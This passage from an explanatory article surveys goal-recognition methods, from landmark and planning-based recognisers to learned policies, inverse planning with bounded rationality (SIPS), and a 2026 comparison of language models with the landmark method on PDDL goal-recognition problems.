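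In the article's tables, the linear program averages 0.63 seconds per problem on the clean records and the planner-based method averages 0.29, although the text describes the linear program as twice as fast. The plans in this benchmark were fairly short, averaging between 9 and 23 actions depending on the task. The planner-based method was far slower in Pereira and colleagues' tests, which included plans of up to 83 actions.

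### Learning a policy for each goal

All these methods need a model that lists the preconditions and effects of every action. For many environments nobody has written one, but there may be a simulator in which a program can practise. In 2022, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi introduced GRAQL (Goal Recognition as Q-Learning) for this situation.

GRAQL learns to reach each candidate goal by trial and error. For each goal $g$ it builds up a table of values $Q_g(s, a)$, which estimate the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. It then converts the values into a policy:

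$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_g(s,a')}}$$

This is another Boltzmann-rational agent. To recognise a goal, GRAQL measures how far the observed behaviour departs from each policy. If we treat the observed agent as one that always takes the action it was seen to take, the best goal is the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_{(s,a) \in O} \log \pi_g(a \mid s)$$

Suppose an agent takes two steps. The policy for goal A gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the policy for goal B gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.40 for A and 0.04 for B, so the two steps are ten times as likely under the policy for A.

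GRAQL needs no planner after training, but the training is slow. In one small grid with fewer than 200 combinations of position and direction, it needed about 200,000 visits to state-action pairs, which took roughly 300 seconds per goal.

### Learning from demonstrations

GRAQL also assumes that the observed agent has learned to act as GRAQL would. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. Someone leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or an office to the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally quick, and this person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work, but a recogniser that uses only the quickest routes can't distinguish the two goals from that move.

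GRAIL learns each policy from demonstrations by agents that were pursuing that goal, so it can pick up such habits. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning:

- Behavioural cloning trains the policy to choose the actions in the demonstrations.
- GAIL trains the policy together with a second network that learns to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. The policy improves as the two become harder to tell apart.
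- AIRL does much the same, but also learns a reward function that would account for the demonstrations.

GRAIL then compares the observed actions $a_t$ with each policy's actions in the same states $s_t$, and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference.

The researchers first recreated the walk to the store in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent started on the western side, with one goal in the northeast and one in the southeast. It always went north first to reach the northern goal and east first to reach the southern one. After seeing 20% to 40% of a walk, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time. GRAQL's F1 score was between 0.3 and 0.5, about what guessing would achieve. (F1 combines precision with the share of each goal's cases that the recogniser finds, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

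This test was easy for GRAIL because the first stretch of the walk always revealed the goal in the demonstrations. GRAQL's low score is more surprising than Elhadad and colleagues suggest. Going east first is efficient for both goals, but going north first is efficient only for the northern one, so a recogniser trained on every shortest route should have identified half of the walks easily. GRAQL may have failed partly because its training had concentrated on routes that start east and barely covered routes that start north.

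The next test made the agent wasteful. It turned around and back again before each action, but otherwise took the same path. Each cell gives the average F1 score over ten runs:

| Agent | Candidate goals | Actions seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Wasteful | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
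| Wasteful | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Optimal | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Optimal | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Demonstrations help most when the agent is wasteful and there are many possible goals. With only two goals, GRAQL does about as well as cloning and better than the other two versions. When the agent is optimal, GRAQL beats cloning throughout. Many of the gaps are uncertain because there were only ten runs and GRAQL's results vary widely. For the wasteful agent with six goals and 30% of its actions visible, the 95% confidence interval is 0.38 to 0.76 for GRAQL and 0.71 to 0.96 for cloning.

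Elhadad and colleagues also tested GRAIL on PandaReach, a simulated robot arm that reaches for one of four points in space. Their baseline was DRACO, which trains a neural network for each goal by trial and error and can therefore handle continuous movements. The recognisers saw only the first 2% of each movement. When the researchers added random noise to the arm's actions, cloning did best, and GRAIL's F1 score exceeded DRACO's by up to about 0.4. The paper is inconsistent about movements without noise: the introduction describes GRAIL as equal to DRACO or slightly worse, while the results section reports that all three versions of GRAIL beat DRACO.

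Cloning also takes little data and compute. It needed seven demonstrations and about five seconds of training per goal in MiniGrid, and 150 demonstrations per goal for the robot arm.

### Learning to recognise goals directly

A neural network can also learn to map actions directly to goals, without a policy for each goal. Chiari and colleagues did this in 2023 with GRNet, which Meneguzzi and colleagues describe as treating recognition as a classification task. Chiari and colleagues train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, on action sequences from agents with known goals. For each fact in the environment, the network estimates how likely it is to be part of the agent's goal. GRNet combines these estimates to score the candidate goals. Because the estimates are for individual facts, GRNet can handle a goal that combines familiar facts in a new way without retraining.

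GRAML, which Shamir and Mirsky presented in 2025, learns a measure of similarity. Its network converts each sequence into a point in an abstract space, and training moves two points together if their sequences led to the same goal and apart if they didn't. To recognise a goal, GRAML picks the one whose example is closest to the new sequence. Adding a candidate goal can take as little as one example, whereas GRAQL and GRAIL would need to train another policy. But one example shows only one way of reaching the goal, so if an agent takes a different route, its sequence may be closer to an example of another goal.

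### Recognising teams

An observer watching several agents may not know which of them are working together. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents MAGR-BB, which infers the teams and each team's goal.

The number of possible answers grows quickly. In their test, four agents form two teams of two, and each team builds a tower of two to four blocks from its own set of seven, which gives 1,092 possible goals per team. The agents can be assigned to the two workspaces in six ways, so there are $6 \times 1{,}092^2 = 7{,}154{,}784$ complete answers.

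GRAQL would need a separate table for every goal. MAGR-BB instead trains a single neural network that takes the state, a possible team and a possible goal as input. The network returns the probability of each action for a member of that team with that goal. MAGR-BB sums the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score, as in the formula for GRAQL.

MAGR-BB can search the answers efficiently because a team's score doesn't depend on the other team's goal:

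1. For one way of dividing up the agents, it scores every goal for each team separately.
2. It adds the best score for each team. No answer with this division can score higher than that.
3. If the total is below the tenth-best complete answer found so far, it discards the division and all 1.2 million answers that go with it.
4. Otherwise it builds complete answers from the best goals downwards, and stops when they no longer make the top ten.

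A new observation can never raise a score, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. So a division whose old total is already too low for the top ten does not need to be recalculated. This method, called branch and bound, gives the same top ten as checking every division, apart from ties.

At the last step, MAGR-BB built 10 complete answers instead of 7.15 million. However, the whole process was only 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast, because much of the remaining work is running the neural network, and the search reduced that work by at most half.

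MAGR-BB correctly identified the teams and both goals by the end of every run, even when up to 20% of the steps were random. On average, it identified the teams after 1.6 steps but both goals only after 6.4, in runs that lasted 7 steps. The teams were probably easy to identify because each had its own blocks, so touching a block showed which team an agent belonged to. Thomas and colleagues ran only five trajectories at each noise level, and the observer saw every action. They leave shared blocks and missing observations for future work.

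### What each method needs in advance

All of these recognisers need candidate goals, but they differ in what else somebody has to supply:

| Method | Needed in advance | To add a candidate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | A model of the actions | Find its landmarks |
| Linear program | A model of the actions and, for unreliable records, an error rate | Solve the program for it |
| GRAQL | A simulator and a reward for each goal | Train another table of values |
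| GRAIL | Demonstrations for each goal; GAIL and AIRL also need a simulator | Collect demonstrations and train another policy |
| GRNet | Action sequences labelled with their goals | Nothing, if its facts are familiar |
| GRAML | Action sequences labelled with their goals | Provide at least one example |
| MAGR-BB | A simulator, a reward, and a list of possible teams | Nothing, if training covered goals of that kind |

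For the engineer and medic in the rescue scene, a researcher could write the model by hand or train a policy for each possible goal in the simulator. Suitable demonstrations are harder to get. Zhang, Guo and colleagues had plenty of recordings of the agent they wanted to explain, but GRAIL, GRNet and GRAML all need recordings of agents whose goals are already known. For a neural network with an unknown goal, those recordings would have to come from other agents, which may pursue the same goals differently.

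## What if the agent makes mistakes or its goal is not on the list?

GRAQL scores each observed action by how likely it would be under the policy for each candidate goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) had already used this idea to model how people infer each other's goals. Its method allows for an agent that occasionally chooses a wrong action, but not for one that plans badly.

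### Inverse planning

Inverse planning begins with ordinary planning. For each candidate goal $g$, a program computes $C_g(s, a)$, the expected cost of reaching the goal from state $s$ if the agent takes action $a$ first. The agent is Boltzmann-rational, so it chooses $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(s,a')}}$$

Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed steps, and then by the prior, gives the posterior:

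$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Suppose an agent at a junction can reach goal A at a cost of 5 by turning left or 7 by turning right, and the costs are reversed for goal B. With $\beta = 1$, an agent heading for A turns left 88% of the time, and one heading for B 12%. If the priors are equal, one left turn gives A a probability of 88%, and a second left turn at a similar junction raises it to 98%. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method applies a similar formula to whole plans.

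To compare the method with people's judgments, Baker and colleagues showed participants a dot moving through a maze with destinations marked A, B and C. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal, so participants didn't have to decide whether it had one. A wall blocked the way, but sometimes had a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall despite the gap, participants thought B was less likely to be its goal, because the gap was a shortcut to B.

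The researchers compared four models:

- **Fixed goal:** the agent heads for one place until it gets there.
- **Changing goal:** after each step, there is some chance that the agent switches to another goal.
- **Subgoal:** the agent may visit one other place on the way.
- **Last move:** only the most recent move counts.

Participants judged the dot's current goal in the first experiment. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they predicted the dot's route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement:

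| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No model fitted people's answers best in all three experiments. The fixed-goal model can explain a detour only as a series of random errors, so its best fit had a low $\beta$, which means a very erratic agent. The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because the models agreed on most of the paths. The rule failed when the dot had moved around a wall with a gap and its latest moves were equally consistent with A and B. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they remembered the earlier detour.

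These correlations measure agreement with people. They don't show how often either the people or the models were right.

### Mistakes that random noise cannot explain

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) use an example to distinguish mistaken actions from mistaken plans. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, the step looks like a slip, but if they walk all the way to the bus stop first, they probably forgot to plan for the keys.

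The Boltzmann formula treats every wasted step as a separate mistake, although a single oversight could explain ten in a row. If each wrong step has a probability of about 12%, as at the junction above, the formula gives those ten steps a probability of about 1 in 1.7 billion.

Irreversible mistakes lead to worse inferences about the goal. In a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent wants one of three gems. Some are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one of Alanqary and colleagues' examples, the agent uses a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. People recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. At that moment, the Boltzmann model instead lowered the red gem's probability and raised the yellow gem's, because yellow was the only gem the agent could still reach.

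### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent whose planning is limited. The agent searches for a plan but gives up after examining a random number of states, which averaged 38 in the main tests. It then carries out the partial plan it has found and searches again from there. The search favours states that seem close to the goal, but its estimate of distance ignores locked doors, so the agent can walk up to a gem without the key it needs.

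The recogniser, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of hypotheses called particles. Each particle holds a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.

1. SIPS draws the particles' goals from the prior and gives every particle the same weight. The main tests used ten particles per candidate goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, SIPS checks whether each particle's plan covers this step. It runs another short search only if the plan has run out or does not cover the current state.
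3. It multiplies each particle's weight by how well the state that the particle predicts matches the observed state.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, SIPS draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. Likely hypotheses get copied and unlikely ones disappear.
5. As an optional extra, it proposes new goals for some particles, or new plans from around the point where their predictions went wrong. This can bring back a goal that step 4 eliminated.

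A goal's probability is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal. SIPS saves time because it plans only as far ahead as the imagined agent does, whereas a planner-based recogniser finds a complete plan for every goal.

In one example, an agent collects a key, opens a door and then goes back for a second key. SIPS rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal at first, then switches to blue, the true goal, when the agent turns back. A Boltzmann model continues to rate yellow as most likely, because it assumes the agent may undo its steps at random. In another example, the agent uses up its only key on the way to the blue gem and can no longer reach any gem. SIPS identifies blue as the goal. A recogniser adapted from the 2010 method eventually gives all three gems the same probability, because no plan can reach any of them.

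### How accurate and how fast is it?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four tasks: a taxi collecting a passenger, Doors, Keys & Gems, spelling words with blocks, and attacks on computer servers. The number of possible states ranged from 125 for the taxi to about $10^{30}$ for the servers. The table covers paths by agents that planned imperfectly. Each cell shows how often (%) the true goal ranked top after a quarter, half and three quarters of the path, then the average seconds per step.

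| Task (candidate goals) | SIPS | Boltzmann model | Planner-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 46 / 50 / 67; 2.3 | 33 / 42 / 92; 0.2 | 33 / 100 / 100; 7.7 |
| Gems (3) | 75 / 75 / 70; 0.9 | 33 / 33 / 33; 133 | 90 / 70 / 83; 3.1 |
| Words (5) | 80 / 90 / 97; 4.4 | 37 / 47 / 53; 61 | 100 / 100 / 100; 39 |
| Servers (20) | 58 / 80 / 80; 27 | 5 / 5 / 5; 1,040 | 100 / 100 / 100; 330 |

The paper's main text compares SIPS only with Boltzmann models, and SIPS easily beats the one in the table on every task except the taxi. But that model's calculations did not finish on the larger tasks, so its scores for gems and servers are no better than guessing. A second version of the Boltzmann model received the states on the test paths in advance. At the three-quarter mark, it ranked the true goal first on 75% of the gem problems, 93% of the word problems and every server problem.

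The planner-based results appear only in the supplement. They are usually the most accurate, even though the test paths came from SIPS's own model of an agent, with the same settings, which should have favoured SIPS. SIPS is faster, by a factor of about 12 on the server task. A method can also be accurate when its posterior is weak. Halfway through the taxi trips, the planner-based method always ranked the true goal first but gave it an average probability of only 35%, barely above the 33% expected by chance.

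SIPS had the opposite problem on the server attacks. From the halfway point, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The spread can be that large only if the probability was close to 1 in about four fifths of the problems and close to 0 in the rest. One likely reason for the near-zero probabilities is that these tests left out step 5, so a goal that lost all its particles could not return.

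The main arguments for SIPS are therefore its speed and its handling of agents that fail. Most of the tasks do not allow irreversible failures, so the evidence that SIPS handles such failures better comes from a few worked examples. On paths produced by five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gems task and 73% in the words task, measured three-quarters of the way through. Those people could abandon a task they had made impossible, and the researchers appear to have recorded only the successful attempts.

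### Do people reason this way?

SIPS's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.89 across ten paths through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.51 for the Boltzmann model that had seen the test states. This was a small pilot study, with eight judges according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

Alanqary and colleagues ran larger experiments and added two more kinds of mistake to the model. The agent can take an action it did not plan, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In one of their animations, an agent that wants to spell "pear" builds "paer" and later corrects it. People identified "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap", which is "paer" backwards, as more likely. An agent can turn "paer" into "reap" by restacking the blocks in the order it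 takes them off, while "pear" takes more steps.

Across 16 animations for each task, the extended model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 for gems and 0.86 for words, higher than any alternative. The Boltzmann model also did well when mistakes were brief, as with slips in the gem maze, where it did slightly better than the extended model, and short-sighted plans in the word task, where recovering took only one or two actions.

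Participants were better at inferring goals than at explaining what had gone wrong. They noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem maze and 70% in the word task, but correctly identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. A model of this kind tracks the agent's plan and its slips, so it can diagnose mistakes that people often can't.

### An agent that cannot see everything

An agent can also look wasteful because it lacks information. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) extends goal recognition to such agents. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that doesn't know the exact state of the world. The agent instead has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and changes as the agent makes observations. The recogniser may also miss some of the agent's actions.

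Ramírez and Geffner's example is someone searching three drawers for item A, item B or both. The chances of finding each item in each drawer are:

| Item | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The searcher overlooks an item 20% of the time, even when it is in the open drawer. An observer sees the searcher open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. This would make little sense if the searcher knew where everything was, but a searcher who wants A would start with drawer 1, try drawer 2 next, and then go back in case they had missed it. The method raises the probability that the searcher wants A from 40% to 53%, and lowers the probability of B from 40% to 31% and of both from 20% to 16%.

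It works as follows:

1. For each goal, a planner estimates the expected cost of reaching the goal from the beliefs an agent might have.
2. A program simulates many runs of a Boltzmann-rational agent with that goal. The agent updates its belief after each thing it sees.
3. The likelihood $P(O \mid G)$ is the share of those runs that contain the observed actions in the right order.
4. Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into a posterior.

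With 10,000 runs per goal, the true goal ranked top in the following percentages of cases:

| Task (candidate goals) | 30% seen | 50% seen | 70% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing or fetching coffee in an office (3) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Searching drawers (3) | 77 | 80 | 93 |
| Cooking with ingredients in unknown cupboards (5) | 73 | 85 | 95 |

Each problem took between 25 and 95 seconds on average. The test agents always took the planner's top-rated action, so the results do not cover agents that lack information and also plan badly.

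The method assumes that the recogniser knows what the agent believes at the start. Suppose someone wants A but wrongly remembers leaving it in drawer 3. In the model, A is never in that drawer, so opening it would count as evidence that the person wants B. Ramírez and Geffner suggest giving the recogniser several possible starting beliefs and inferring the belief and the goal together, but did not test this. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that jointly infers what a person believes, wants and has seen.

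In the rescue scene, walking to an empty room is not a mistake if the agent doesn't yet know it is empty. A recogniser could read directly from the state what the engineer and medic know, instead of inferring it.

### Goals that nobody listed

All these methods divide the probability among the candidate goals, so if the true goal is missing, the other goals' probabilities still add up to 1, and one of them may look almost certain. A longer list reduces the risk but takes more computation. With 9 to 11 lettered blocks, for example, an agent can spell between about 150 and 800 English words, each a possible goal.

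*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's progress to suggest candidate goals. Suppose an agent puts I on top of a stack that reads "nk". "Pink" is an obvious guess. If the agent then puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to remove T before using P. Inverse planning rules out "pink" at this point, but completing the letters doesn't, because the stack still reads "ink".

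After each action, their version of SIPS does the following:

1. A simple statistical model of spelling proposes a few words that complete one of the towers. It usually starts with the tower the agent has just added to. If that doesn't look like part of a word, it considers whether the agent was trying to reach a block underneath.
2. For each new word, SIPS works out how likely all the actions so far would be if that were the goal. It multiplies this by the word's prior and divides by the probability that the spelling model would propose the word. Without the division, words that are easy to propose would have an unfair advantage.
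3. It updates the weights of the words it was already considering.
4. It draws a small set from the old and new words in proportion to their weights, and merges any duplicates.

The researchers tested this on 16 scenarios with 100 participants, who could guess any English word of three to eight letters. They compared it with inverse planning over every word that the blocks could spell, and with the spelling model alone. Accuracy here means the average probability given to the true word:

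| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling model alone, 20 guesses | 0.147 | 0.001 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 guesses | 0.177 | 0.08 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 20 guesses, slower planner | 0.204 | 2.14 |
| Every word | 0.153 | 7.31 |
| Every word, slower planner | 0.186 | 37.95 |

Part of the reason the shortcut beats the full calculation may be that the measure gives a higher score to a method that concentrates on a few likely words than to one that spreads some probability over hundreds. With only two guesses, the results also vary a lot from run to run. The shortcut's advantage in speed is clearer than its advantage on this measure.

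Open-ended SIPS also matched people's guesses most closely, though only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with them was 0.35 with two guesses, compared with 0.31 for the full calculation and 0.30 to 0.32 for the spelling model. The overlap between two random halves of the participants was 0.44.

SIPS resembles people partly because it makes some of the same errors. In one scenario the word was "chump", but the first moves suggested "jump" or "hump". Most people did not think of "chump" until the last step, and SIPS with two guesses did not propose it until then either. The full calculation gave "chump" a noticeable probability two actions earlier. A good model of how people infer goals is therefore not always the most accurate at recognising them.

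Even this method relies on a dictionary. If an agent only wanted to build the tallest possible tower, SIPS would still return a word. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) goes further by inferring a robot demonstrator's intent as a Python program. The program can specify subgoals, their order and constraints on continuous quantities without anyone having to list them in advance.

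## Do language models recognise goals as well as these algorithms?

In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues gave four language models standard goal recognition problems and compared their results with those of the landmark method, which scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved. When every action was visible, one language model nearly matched the landmark method and the other three fell well short. But that model generated about six to nine times as many tokens per problem as the second best, so the test doesn't show whether the others lacked the ability or just didn't reason at enough length.

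Other researchers use a language model for only part of the task and inverse planning or another conventional program for the rest. These combinations usually do better than the same language model alone. However, most of the evidence comes from older models, and much of it measures agreement with people rather than how often the answer was right.

### The direct test

The problems came from four planning tasks:

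- **Blocks World:** stacking lettered blocks, with about 20 candidate goals per problem.
- **Campus:** inferring what a student is doing from a few movements, with two candidate goals.
- **Driverlog:** moving drivers, trucks and packages, with about seven candidate goals.
- **Dock-Worker Robots:** moving many interdependent objects, with about seven candidate goals and plans that average 52 actions.

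Each prompt contained the PDDL model of the actions, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. The language model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score, and finally explain its reasoning.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are commercial models from OpenAI. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, are small enough to run on a single graphics card. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, spread, and precision in per cent, averaged over all the problems:

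| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 / 1.3 / 39.4 | 98.8 / 1.2 / 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 / 4.9 / 27.6 | 96.9 / 1.3 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 / 4.6 / 14.9 | 78.5 / 1.3 / 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 / 4.1 / 16.4 | 44.8 / 1.8 / 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 / 0.1 / 3.0 | 24.5 / 0.3 / 23.9 |

At 10% observability, GPT-OSS has much higher accuracy than the landmark method but clearly lower precision, because it often gives many goals the same top score. In Blocks World, where a record at this level contains fewer than two actions on average, GPT-OSS returned an average of 6.6 of the 20 goals and included the right one 63% of the time. The landmark method returned 1.3 goals on average and included the right one 44% of the time. Precision was 20% for GPT-OSS and 38% for the landmark method.

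GPT-OSS was right to return several goals, since two actions can't identify one word among 20. On block problems with the same average number of candidates, Ramírez and Geffner's exact method still had an average of 10.3 goals left at this point. The landmark method can also return several goals. Pereira and colleagues let it return every goal within a chosen margin of the best score, but Gusmão and colleagues counted only the goals with the best score. The gap between 67% and 45% is therefore weak evidence of which recogniser made better use of the observed actions.

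When given a tenth of the actions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o did only slightly better than picking one candidate goal at random, which would give a precision of about 10% across these problems. On Dock-Worker Robots, GPT-5.4's precision was 9%, below the about 14% expected from guessing.

The Campus results show how misleading accuracy can be. GPT-4o had 100% accuracy at every level of observability, which Gusmão and colleagues take as a sign that world knowledge is enough for such a simple task. But at 10% observability, GPT-4o returned an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals. It nearly always named both, and its precision was 53%.

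With the whole plan visible, the results by task were:

| Task | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 100 / 86 | 99 / 95 | 77 / 60 | 41 / 26 |
| Campus | 100 / 100 | 87 / 83 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97 |
| Driverlog | 100 / 90 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 84 | 46 / 36 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 93 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 54 / 52 | 25 / 13 |

Each cell gives accuracy and precision in per cent. GPT-OSS equals or beats the landmark method on precision in every domain except Campus, which has only 15 problems. GPT-5.4 does well on Driverlog and much worse on Dock-Worker Robots, where plans are longer.

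Between the two extremes, the landmark method was more precise than GPT-OSS. At 50% observability, its precision was 64% against 54% for GPT-OSS, although GPT-OSS had the higher accuracy (77% against 69%). The landmark method took less than five seconds per problem, while GPT-OSS took between half a minute and three and a half minutes on a modest graphics card.

### Did GPT-4o ignore the evidence?

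Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o kept relying on its prior knowledge of the tasks, however many actions it was given. Its accuracy was 44% with a tenth of the actions, fell to 32% with more of them, and was 45% with all of them.

But GPT-4o did make some use of the extra actions. It returned 4.1 goals on average at the start and only 1.8 at the end. If it had dropped goals at random, its accuracy would have fallen to around 20%. Instead, it kept its accuracy and its precision doubled. The exception is Dock-Worker Robots, where its precision fell from 16% to 13%, about what guessing would achieve.

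Qwen's results probably don't show how more evidence affects its ability to infer goals, because its accuracy swings in ways that suggest failed outputs more than failed inferences. On Driverlog, Qwen identified the goal 81% of the time when it saw 70% of the actions, and never when it saw all of them. On Campus, its accuracy went from 80% to 0%, 7%, 100% and back to 0% as it saw more actions. For many problems it returned an empty answer after generating thousands of tokens, and one answer consisted entirely of "You put x on table."

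### Reasoning effort

The order of the output matters here because a language model generates one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what comes before it. Gusmão and colleagues asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that starts its answer immediately has to score 20 goals before writing out any reasoning. They chose this order to stop a model's explanation from swaying its scores. They argue that GPT-4o's flat accuracy "reflects a genuine failure to integrate evidence".

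GPT-OSS is a reasoning model that works at length before it answers, so the order of the answer hardly constrains it. It generated between about 6,800 and 11,200 tokens per problem, depending on observability, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900.

GPT-5.4 can also reason at length, but judging by its token counts, it seems to have barely done so here. With 10% of the actions visible, it generated 469 tokens on Campus, where it had to score two goals, and 1,364 on Blocks World, where it had to score about 20. That is roughly 50 tokens per additional goal, and writing out a goal with its score takes up much of that, which leaves few tokens for reasoning.

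The comparison between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 therefore confounds ability with the amount of reasoning. GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the experiments, most likely because it worked through the problem first. Longer output alone isn't enough, since Qwen generated the most tokens and did worst. Testing the same model with more and less reasoning would settle whether reasoning made the difference. Gusmão and colleagues propose putting the reasoning before the scores as a next step.

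Evidence from planning supports this interpretation. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new planning problems in PDDL and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa et al. attribute this jump to GPT-5's training for reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner. On some problems, Gemini used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

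Gusmão and colleagues write that models which plan about as well as conventional algorithms "collapse" at recognising goals. However, the planning scores come from models that reasoned at length, whereas GPT-5.4 apparently didn't do so in the recognition tests. The contrast may therefore have nothing to do with the difference between the two tasks.

They also describe the planning ability of language models as knowledge about familiar domains, which disappears when the names of objects and actions are disguised. This was true of earlier models. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, GPT-4.1 solved no problems and GPT-5 solved 152, down from 205, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, down from 245. Its reasoning showed that it had recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. Across the other four, which it did not identify, it solved only seven fewer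 problems than with the original names. Nobody seems to have tested goal recognition with disguised names.

Newer models have since surpassed all four models in the recognition test, but no comparable test of the newer models appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The GPT-4o results in particular reflect a generation of models that could hardly plan.

### Missing actions that nobody mentioned

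When the whole plan is visible, a recogniser can find the goal by applying the actions to the initial state and checking which candidate goal is true at the end, without considering what the agent wants. GPT-OSS did something close to this. In one Blocks World problem, its only observation was that the agent had stacked D on E. It worked out the resulting state and counted how many facts of each candidate goal were already true. The correct goal had three such facts and no other goal had more than two, so GPT-OSS ranked the correct goal first.

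GPT-OSS turned these counts into scores by dividing each by their total, 35. The top goal received 3/35, or 8.6%, and any goal with two facts received 5.7%. These scores add up to 1, but they aren't a Bayesian posterior, because they don't depend on how likely an agent with each goal would be to stack D on E.

The method works well at 100% observability but badly in the middle of a plan, where GPT-OSS sometimes misidentified a temporary arrangement of blocks as the final one. The landmark method is less prone to this error because it also counts steps the agent has completed and later undone.

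The prompt made missing actions harder to handle because it described the observations as "a simple list of executed actions" and didn't mention that some might be missing. Removing actions from a plan usually leaves an impossible sequence, such as picking up the same block twice without putting it down. In one problem, GPT-OSS noted the contradiction and carried on, but in another it concluded that it could infer nothing and gave every goal the same score. Qwen once called the sequence impossible and stopped. GPT-5.4 sometimes correctly inferred what must have happened between the listed actions.

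A person given the same instructions might also have concluded that the record was faulty. The landmark method avoided this problem because its designers built it for incomplete records. The results under partial observability therefore partly measure how each language model reacts to an unexplained contradiction.

### Explanations that contradict the scores

Gusmão and colleagues also read the explanations. They give examples of errors but don't count them, so it is unclear how common each error is. Several of them still matter for anyone who wants to use a language model to explain behaviour.

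In one problem where the agent put down block D, GPT-4o gave all the candidate goals the same score. Its explanation was that none of them mentioned D in a way that would help, which was false because several did. The answer still counted as accurate because the returned set contained every goal, including the true one.

In another case, the agent had put R on the table, A on W and T on H. GPT-4o gave a score of 1 to a goal with M on O and O on W, and described it as the only goal that fitted the observations. None of the actions it cited involved O, and M appeared only because T was temporarily placed on it. GPT-4o also sometimes described a block as important and then gave scores that did not take it into account.

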